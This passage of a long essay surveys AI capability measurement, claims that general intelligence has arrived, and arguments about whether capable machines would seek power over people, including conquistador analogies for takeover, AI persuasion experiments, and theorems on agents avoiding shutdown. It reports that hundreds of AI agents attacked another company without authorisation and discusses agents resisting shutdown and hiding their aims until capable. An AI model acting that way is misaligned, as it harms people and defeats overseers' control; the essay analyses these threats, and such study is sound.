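where β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that a system has a horizon of 16 hours and that β is 1. On a four-hour task, its odds are 4 to 1, so it succeeds 80% of the time. On a 32-hour task it succeeds a third of the time. The horizon therefore does not mean that a system can work reliably for 16 hours, and it does not measure how long the system itself takes.

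In the original data, the horizon of the best systems doubled roughly twice a year from 2019, and about every four months more recently. The measurements then became hard to interpret. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains why she already thought in March that this was much too low. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after the previous record-holder, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five.

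But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of over a year of progress at four months per doubling. METR had few tasks that long, and it had often guessed how long people would need for them. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR updated its time horizon plot in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

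Two independent reanalyses disagree with parts of METR's method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether tasks get steadily harder for AI as the time people need for them doubles. It found a steady rise only for tasks that take people more than half an hour. Two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as half-hour tasks. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

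METR averaged only the successful attempts when it estimated how long tasks take people, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting the failures as well raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the times for those tasks are too short, and correcting them could change the doubling time too.

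The growth rate is therefore much better established than the horizon itself.

### Test scores and ordinary work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figures were 13% and 35%.

These numbers fit METR's formula if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured on its own tasks in the spring, but the horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's.

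Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from company data. Using a threshold of 80% success instead of 50%, he finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's plot would predict. OpenAI's figures for March and October are consistent with this. If we extend the curve to 80%, well outside the range of the data, the horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Agents now sometimes finish long jobs that they used to fail at, but they are still unreliable at short ones. People who check all of an agent's work will therefore notice much more progress than people who need to leave it unsupervised.

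Naam thinks researchers choose benchmark tasks that a computer can mark, and that real work is messier. He is probably right that this explains most of the gap in level, but OpenAI's estimates also depend on the company's own judgements of how long each task takes and whether the agent succeeded.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests, and it can compare systems that took different ones. The best score rose fairly steadily, from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. But the index cannot show when machines reached the human level, because Epoch based the scale on AI systems, not people.

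Benchmarks also can't show how much better one system is than another, though they can rank them. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the size of a difference in score may mean very little. On a test of whether a system could make scientific breakthroughs, a rise from 0% to 1% might change the world, while a rise from 50% to 51% might change nothing.

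METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI systems more often fail to string many actions together than to do any single one. Suppose a task needs 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. Smooth improvement in the steps can therefore look like a jump in the results, so whether AI progress looks smooth or sudden depends largely on what people choose to measure. This helps to explain why Astra looks like part of a steady trend on Epoch's index and like a sudden breakthrough on ARC-AGI-3.

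### Strange intelligence

Machines have passed people at different abilities at different times. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who objected to any single scale of intelligence, call the result "strange intelligence". They expect it to last, with AI systems becoming superhuman without first being broadly humanlike. Someone who waits for a machine that thinks like a person before worrying about superintelligence may therefore wait too long.

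Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that a single mistake does not show that a machine lacks general intelligence. For example, researchers can make a neural network mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways that people cannot see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the networks were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that the networks understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, they argue, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with a high IQ in people.

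This is a good rule for interpreting one failure or one success, but it works less well as a defence when failures are common and serious, as they still are in OpenAI's research work. Their prediction that people will keep some advantages is also less convincing than the rest of the argument. They base it on the difference between brains and machines, but a calculator is very different from a brain, and nobody is better than a calculator at arithmetic.

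### Has general intelligence already arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, claim that it does. They assume that humans have general intelligence. Children, average adults and Einstein all count as having it, though their abilities differ enormously, so it can't require perfection, mastery of every subject, or the ability to do everything people can. They argue that current language models qualify if we ask of a machine only what we ask of an individual person.

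Chen and colleagues cite several successes, some of which Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Language models have also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments later supported. One objection is that these systems do nothing until somebody gives them a task. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence does not require independence, since an oracle that only answered questions could still be very intelligent.

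Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the conclusion that people are no longer "alone in the space of general intelligence". Much of the disagreement since then has been about what was being compared. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object that human intelligence is social, embodied and mainly a property of groups. The cultural account of human success supports this objection, since an isolated person would know very little. But language models learned from the same shared knowledge, and they can also work in groups. The objection changes the comparison to one between human societies and large numbers of AI systems, which is harder to make and may not favour humans.

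Others object that we know people are intelligent in a way that we don't know machines are, because the concept of intelligence came from studying people. People who pass an exam can usually do the things that normally go with it, whereas a machine may have learned to pass without them. This is a reason to test machines more widely than people and not to rely on the Turing test or the olympiad alone. But it does not show that a machine that passed every such test would still lack general intelligence.

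*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post about the article, answers the article's title question yes in one sense and no in another, which seems right. General intelligence comes in degrees, and current systems clearly have a good deal of it. It would be much harder to argue that they match skilled people in every area. OpenAI, for example, defines artificial general intelligence in terms of economically valuable work, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that Astra's game scores do not show whether it meets that standard.

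### Copying and inventing

Another view is that AI systems only pass on what people have already worked out. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, comparable to writing, print and markets. On this view, a language model is a new way for people to use what other people know, not a mind, and asking whether it is smarter than a person makes as little sense as asking that about a library. Gopnik had also contrasted these models with young children, who experiment with an unfamiliar toy until they discover how it works.

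ARC-AGI-3 tests roughly that ability. Astra had to experiment with games that nobody had explained to it, which takes more than stored knowledge, and it usually needed fewer moves than people did.

Children still learn from much less language than AI models do. A child who hears 15,000 words a day has heard about 55 million by the age of ten. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which is 200,000 times as many. This comparison overstates the child's advantage, because she also learns from everything she sees and touches, and evolution shaped her brain before she heard a word. But it still suggests that she learns far more efficiently from scratch. Astra may match people at learning a new game only because it has already learned so much else, although the same is true of the adults who played against it.

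Mathematics offers a clearer test of invention because a computer can check a new result. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The biggest claim came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

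The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is wrong by only 38,262. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for the first x whole numbers is always smaller than

√x · ln x / 8π

which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion. Without the hypothesis, nobody could rule out much larger errors for numbers too big to check.

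Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematics library certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The organisations had run several independent checking programs, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result.

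Alpöge chose the general approach. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives his account of what Claude added. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis in a different setting, called function fields, but one ingredient of that proof is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude found a substitute, a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

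Claude made its discovery as people often do, by applying a method from one area of mathematics to another, and it could do so only because people had developed both areas. But it cannot have copied the missing step, because no one had found it. The result therefore counts strongly against the idea that these systems can only transmit human culture. Farrell and colleagues could still reply that a person chose the problem and the approach, and that people will decide what the proof is good for.

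thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This resembles cumulative culture on a small scale, since a later version improved on an earlier one that no person could have written alone. The 2024 experiments with bees and chimpanzees found no such improvement. However, cumulative culture also requires others to be able to take up the knowledge, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that nobody yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

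### What machines still do badly

Machines now have many of the abilities that people once thought were unique to humans, including grammar, analogy and proving new theorems. They have made less progress in matching human judgement. In METR's November tests, AI systems were asked to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

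A likely reason is the way developers train these systems. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the answer immediately, as it can with code or a proof. But a researcher who chooses a new direction may not learn for years whether it was a good choice. OpenAI found a similar pattern within a single job, where its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the software that runs finished models.

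The evidence on writing conflicts. Chen and colleagues cite research in which readers preferred literary texts by language models to those by human experts, while thezvi, who uses these systems constantly, still calls them remarkably bad at writing. Both could be right, because readers may enjoy one passage but tire of the style when every passage sounds the same.

AI's physical skills also lag behind those of humans, though less than they used to. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind robotics system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is one failure in every 25 attempts at a single repeated job, whereas a toddler can pick up almost any small object in an unfamiliar room.

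These weaknesses look like differences of degree. Agents already do some of the work that calls for judgement. People also take years to learn good judgement about research, from their own failures and from experienced colleagues who tell them that an idea is not worth pursuing. Machines might learn it the same way, but developers cannot generate that sort of feedback millions of times a day.

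## Would more capable machines hold power over us as we do over other animals?

A machine could outdo every mathematician and programmer without having any control over people. The best-known argument that it would gain control comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose survival, as Bostrom also observed, now depends on people. About ten million years ago, the gorillas' ancestors accidentally produced the line that led to humans. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

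The worry is older than computers. In 1847 Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, wrote that improved calculating machines might learn to repair their own defects and then produce ideas beyond human understanding. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), people ban machines for fear that humans will become to machines what farm animals are to humans.

The argument assumes that greater intelligence brings power, and that whoever has more power decides what happens to everyone else. Gorillas illustrate the second assumption. Mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, and Information Matters reports that conservation has since brought their number up to around 1,000. People caused most of the decline and then the recovery. The example shows that the more powerful species decides, but what machines would decide depends on their aims.

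Power over another species also has limits. People are far more intelligent than rats but have failed for centuries to get rid of them, because rats are numerous and breed quickly. Humans are also numerous and live almost everywhere, but they breed slowly, and most depend on farms, power grids and supply chains that an adversary could disrupt. They would be harder to control than gorillas but probably easier than rats.

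### One clever machine or many

Russell assumes that humans control other species because of their intelligence. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks this is wrong if it refers to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes nearly all his power to his society's collective brain and to the institutions that let millions of strangers cooperate.

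If Grace is right, a single machine somewhat cleverer than any person would gain little. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century.

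Rough arithmetic shows how much the number of machines matters. A hundred thousand people working for three years do 300,000 years of work. One machine as good as a person but 100 times as fast would need 3,000 years to do the same work, and a thousand such machines would need three. This estimate is too simple, because much of the project consisted of building factories, which fast thinking does not speed up much, and no large job divides perfectly. But a developer that can run one copy of a system can often run thousands.

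Alan Turing expected something like this in 1951. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon surpass people, partly because they would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity knows. Her objection is therefore strong against the lone genius machine of many stories, but much weaker against a large population of machines that share what they learn. She thinks systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

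Besides knowledge, Bob's society gives him the right to own property, sign contracts and vote. People can refuse to give machines these rights. When a company sells the work of an AI system, the company keeps the money, so a machine could add enormously to the world's wealth and have no more power than before. However, an AI agent needs access to files, accounts and other software to be very useful, so companies have a strong reason to keep granting it more access.

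### Small groups that took over empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that someone could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had over 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace. He then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the capital in 1520, but he returned the following year with a much larger army and took it.

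Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, and his opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo does not think better weapons alone explain this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He credits the conquerors with better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests such as that of the Canary Islands. He concludes that an AI system might take over with only a modest advantage. It might start by advising one human faction in a war and end up ruling through the people who obeyed it.

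The strongest objection concerns disease. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his successor, which started a civil war between two of the emperor's surviving sons. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and argued that this was because Africans, unlike Indigenous Americans, already had immunity to these diseases. In response, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

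His best answer is Albuquerque, who had no help from plague. But Albuquerque's conquest was the least complete, because he wanted ports, not whole empires, and he failed to take Aden, which controlled the way into the Red Sea.

About 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. The people of Tlaxcala, enemies of the Aztecs, could reasonably have thought that they were using Cortés, but after the victory the Spanish broke their treaties and ruled their allies as well. The allies' role weakens the idea that 500 men conquered an empire but not the comparison with AI, because Kokotajlo expects a machine to work through human allies too.

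Much of what we know about Cortés's cunning comes from Cortés and his companions, who had reason to exaggerate it. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts also presented the conquest as a just war and made the native people seem childlike.

Kokotajlo also says that the conquerors had few failures, but there were some disasters. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The three famous victories show that small forces sometimes win, which is enough for Kokotajlo's argument, but they don't show how often this happens.

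None of these conquests involved a difference in intelligence. The Spanish had the same sort of brains as the Aztecs and Incas, but different knowledge, weapons and experience, and immunity to certain diseases. The cases therefore do not support Russell's assumption that intelligence brings power. They suggest that a group can gain power over a much larger one without being cleverer, in which case machines could do so before they were superintelligent.

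### What intelligence cannot buy

Grace lists things other than intelligence that help people gain power, including money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty. Machines start with few of these, and people who cannot tell what goals a machine has have good reason not to trust it. Greater intelligence also does not always bring much more power. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them, and Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

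The income figures are weak evidence about machines, because a clever person has only 24 hours a day and cannot make copies of herself. Grace's comparison with corporations is harder to answer. Corporations can do things that no individual can, they seek power, and they pursue profit, which is not the same as human welfare. The usual argument for catastrophe from AI seems to apply to them too, yet few people expect them to destroy the species. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or resign. Grace answers that the argument about AI should then include this difference, and she is right. But a corporation staffed mostly by machines would lose much of that protection.

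The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the subject. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they distinguish capability from power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more human jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that society can govern it much as it has governed other powerful inventions.

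The distinction is useful because a very capable system with no access to anything has no power, but people may give it that access. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan himself seemed to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of their companies' big decisions. An executive who always follows a machine's advice is still legally in charge, but the machine has most of the influence.

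Russell gives an example of machines gaining power over people gradually. Airlines first used computers to draw up flight schedules, then to assign crews and book seats, and later to reroute planes when something went wrong. On 3 April 2018 a computer fault delayed or cancelled 15,000 flights in Europe. Switching the computers off would have been very expensive, even though no machine had seized power.

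Intelligence may also fail to bring power because some things are impossible to predict. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every d days, a forecast that starts with an error e stays useful until the error reaches E, which takes

T = d × log₂(E / e)

If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. The real limit is tighter, since errors in small features such as individual storms grow much faster. Grace thinks AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, and that complicated schemes in human affairs might fail for similar reasons.

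Uncertainty about events would be a serious obstacle to a machine that planned every step of a takeover in advance. It would matter less to a machine that adjusted as events unfolded. Its opponents would face the same uncertainty, and the machine would only need to handle it somewhat better than they did. Cortés could not have predicted that a second Spanish army would land behind him, but he handled the situation better than its commander did.

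### Persuading people

A machine that could persuade people would need much less power of its own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

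The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers could win up to £1,000. Another group came from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
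|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. It made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

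In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. This is the kind of speed advantage Bostrom described, and the experiments give no evidence that the machines understood people better than the debaters did.

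When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared within five months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people outside a study can end the conversation.

The results therefore do not suggest that a machine could talk anyone into anything. Holding many conversations at once could make up for some of this limit. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers, and 10,000 copies of a system could hold as many in a quarter of an hour if that many people were willing to talk. Much of the resulting power might go to people rather than the machines. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the systems could decide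 which positions their models argue for.

### Breaking into computers

The ability to break into computers is a more direct source of power, since computers control money, communications and much of industry. In a supply-chain attack, for example, an intruder tampers with software that many organisations get from the same supplier, and so can reach all of them at once. A machine that could do this could gain access without permission, so refusing it money, accounts or legal rights would protect people less.

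Skill at finding weaknesses does not by itself show what a machine could do to a well-defended network. Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses first, so better attackers may not gain much if defenders improve as quickly. But machines might choose their own targets and cooperate in attacking them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together, without authorisation, to attack another company.

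### What the gorillas never had

Gorillas had no say in the evolution of humans. The Taipei Times (2024) argues in a commentary on the gorilla problem that the gorillas' ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species by pure chance, whereas a machine that outsmarts people would not be an accident in that sense. People know roughly what they are trying to make, and they can test a system before they release it, limit its access, or decide not to build it.

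People can also use the machines' abilities. Gorillas could not borrow human inventions to defend themselves against humans, but Grace notes that any advanced AI system would face people equipped with other AI tools. These tools would narrow the gap between people and the system, particularly in large, slow tasks such as science, where the time spent consulting a tool hardly matters. They would help less in a fast-moving conflict. People would also need to trust their tools, which is harder if they understand them as poorly as the system the tools are meant to check.

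Early machines will also depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, whereas humans never needed gorillas. Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought people would feel greatly humbled even then. Russell does not consider switching off a superintelligent machine realistic. Doing so may be a good safeguard against weaker machines, if people notice the danger while they can still manage without them.

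Choosing the design is the most important of these advantages, but humanity does not choose as a single group. Russell puts the economic value of human-level AI in the thousands of trillions of dollars, and expects this incentive to overwhelm vague objections. He also thinks a ban would be hard to enforce, because researchers make much of the progress on whiteboards worldwide. A company that holds back may only let a competitor build it first. Developers also train their systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they control the result less closely than the word "design" suggests.

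Russell thinks the outcome depends on whether people keep enough understanding, authority and autonomy as they build the machines. If they do, machinery can multiply what each person is able to do. As an example of people losing that control, he describes a worker in an online retailer's warehouse. Her employer knowingly chose an arrangement in which robots bring her the storage bins, making her more productive than her predecessors, but algorithms decide where she stands and which items she picks.

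## Would a machine made by humans keep human aims?

Some gorilla populations have recovered because people wanted them to. If machines ever had that kind of power over people, the outcome would depend on the machines' aims.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the common assumption that a more intelligent machine would want to dominate confuses intelligence with motivation. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal comes from somewhere else. Human intelligence evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, so people reason well and also like to beat rivals and amass resources. A designed machine, he argues, could just as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, which happily barbecue themselves for people to eat. Shermer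 (2017) quotes an earlier version of the argument, in which Pinker complained that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and suggested that AI might instead develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to rule.

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Female orangutans, which are also very intelligent, do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that the drive has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. LeCun later told the Financial Times that intelligence does not lead to a drive to dominate even in humans, and Business Insider reports that he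 gave Albert Einstein as an example.

These cases refute the idea that intelligence by itself brings a wish to dominate. But a machine could do harm without that wish, just as a farmer who drains a marsh to get a dry field kills the frogs without wanting to dominate them. LeCun and Zador also wrote that a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, which assumes that people know how to set them.

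Pinker added in 2018 that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. That is much less reassuring now, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company without authorisation in July 2026. Whatever led to the attack, the agents did not inherit the behaviour from ape ancestors.

### Why a harmless goal might lead to power

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal could still do harm. He expected any sufficiently advanced system to develop certain tendencies unless its designers counteracted them. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. More computing power would help it, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to avoid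 being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It has a reason to spread copies of itself too, in case one is destroyed.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes two general claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and Pinker would agree with it. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If that is right, a machine could seek power even if its makers never gave it that goal.

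Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the whole planet, people included, into computers to do it. Pinker thinks such scenarios refute themselves. They require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to hand it control without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but cannot work out what people meant. His point about testing is reasonable, although people may hand over control gradually, as companies are already doing. His point about understanding conflicts with his own argument that being clever is different from wanting something. If that is so, a machine could understand exactly what people meant and have no inclination to do it, just as a con artist can understand a victim's wishes without wanting to fulfil them.

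### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to express the argument mathematically. They model the world as a finite set of states. An agent moves between them, collects a reward in each, and always chooses whatever brings it the most reward over time.

In Turner and colleagues' main example, the agent starts at a junction. One path leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave, another to a room with one place where it can stay put, and a third to a room with two. The researchers take any set of rewards, shuffle them among the states in every possible way, and ask what the agent would do in most of the shuffles.

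An agent that cares only about the long run wants to settle in the best place it can reach. Suppose it can settle in four places, one of which is shutdown. If all the rewards are different, shutdown is best in at most a quarter of the ways of assigning the rewards to the places, so the agent does better by avoiding it in at least three quarters of them. The original theorem guaranteed only half. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved the higher figure in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. With n places to settle, shutdown is best in at most 1/n of the assignments. In Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of situations, so perhaps only one set of rewards in a million would make immediate death the best choice.

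Turner and colleagues also give a definition of power:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect if it started in state s.
- R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which it did nothing to earn.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for agents that care more about the future.
- E means the average over many possible sets of rewards.

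Power here means the ability to do well whatever your goals turn out to be. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent in the shutdown state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two places takes the better one and gets 2/3 on average.

The proof is sound, but it assumes an optimal agent that sees the whole state of the world. Real agents are rarely optimal and seldom see everything. The proof also counts every shuffle equally, even though developers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledged all of this. They only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and did not claim to understand when seeking power means taking it from others.

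In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the conjecture would not be enough to support the argument for catastrophe, which needs the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with most of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

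His cleverest objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most sets of rewards favour going in. Either we could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and ignore how many there are. In the second case, the number of states outside the shutdown state does not tell us much either. This is a serious problem, because the number of states depends on how somebody chose to describe the world.

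Thorstad also doubts that shuffling has anything to do with how agents acquire their values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Listing more crimes he might have committed adds many more shuffles that would make him a criminal, but it does not make him any more likely to commit a crime.

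The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argued that disempowering people might reduce a machine's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. This matters because a stolen penny would slightly improve a thief's chances of achieving almost any goal, but hardly anyone would steal one for that reason.

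The theorem shows that a machine doesn't need primate instincts to have a reason to avoid shutdown, since an arbitrary goal would usually give it one, but nobody gives machines arbitrary goals. Thorstad's comparison with himself works only if training gives a machine decent values as reliably as his upbringing gave them to him.

### Evolution and contraception

Humans are the only known case of an optimising process producing a general intelligence. Evolution favoured whatever spread an animal's genes. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and these habits spread their genes even though apes don't know what genes are. Humans can work out what spreads their genes, but this did not become their reason for eating or having sex. They even invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

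In 2022, Nate Soares drew a lesson for AI from human evolution, in a passage that *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes. He argued that apes might have looked well aligned with what evolution selected for, but when their descendants became much more capable, the new abilities worked in many unfamiliar situations and the old alignment did not. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces the idea to essays that Soares and Yudkowsky wrote that year. They infer that an AI system might behave as its makers intended throughout its training and then, once it was more capable, find better ways of getting what it really wanted.

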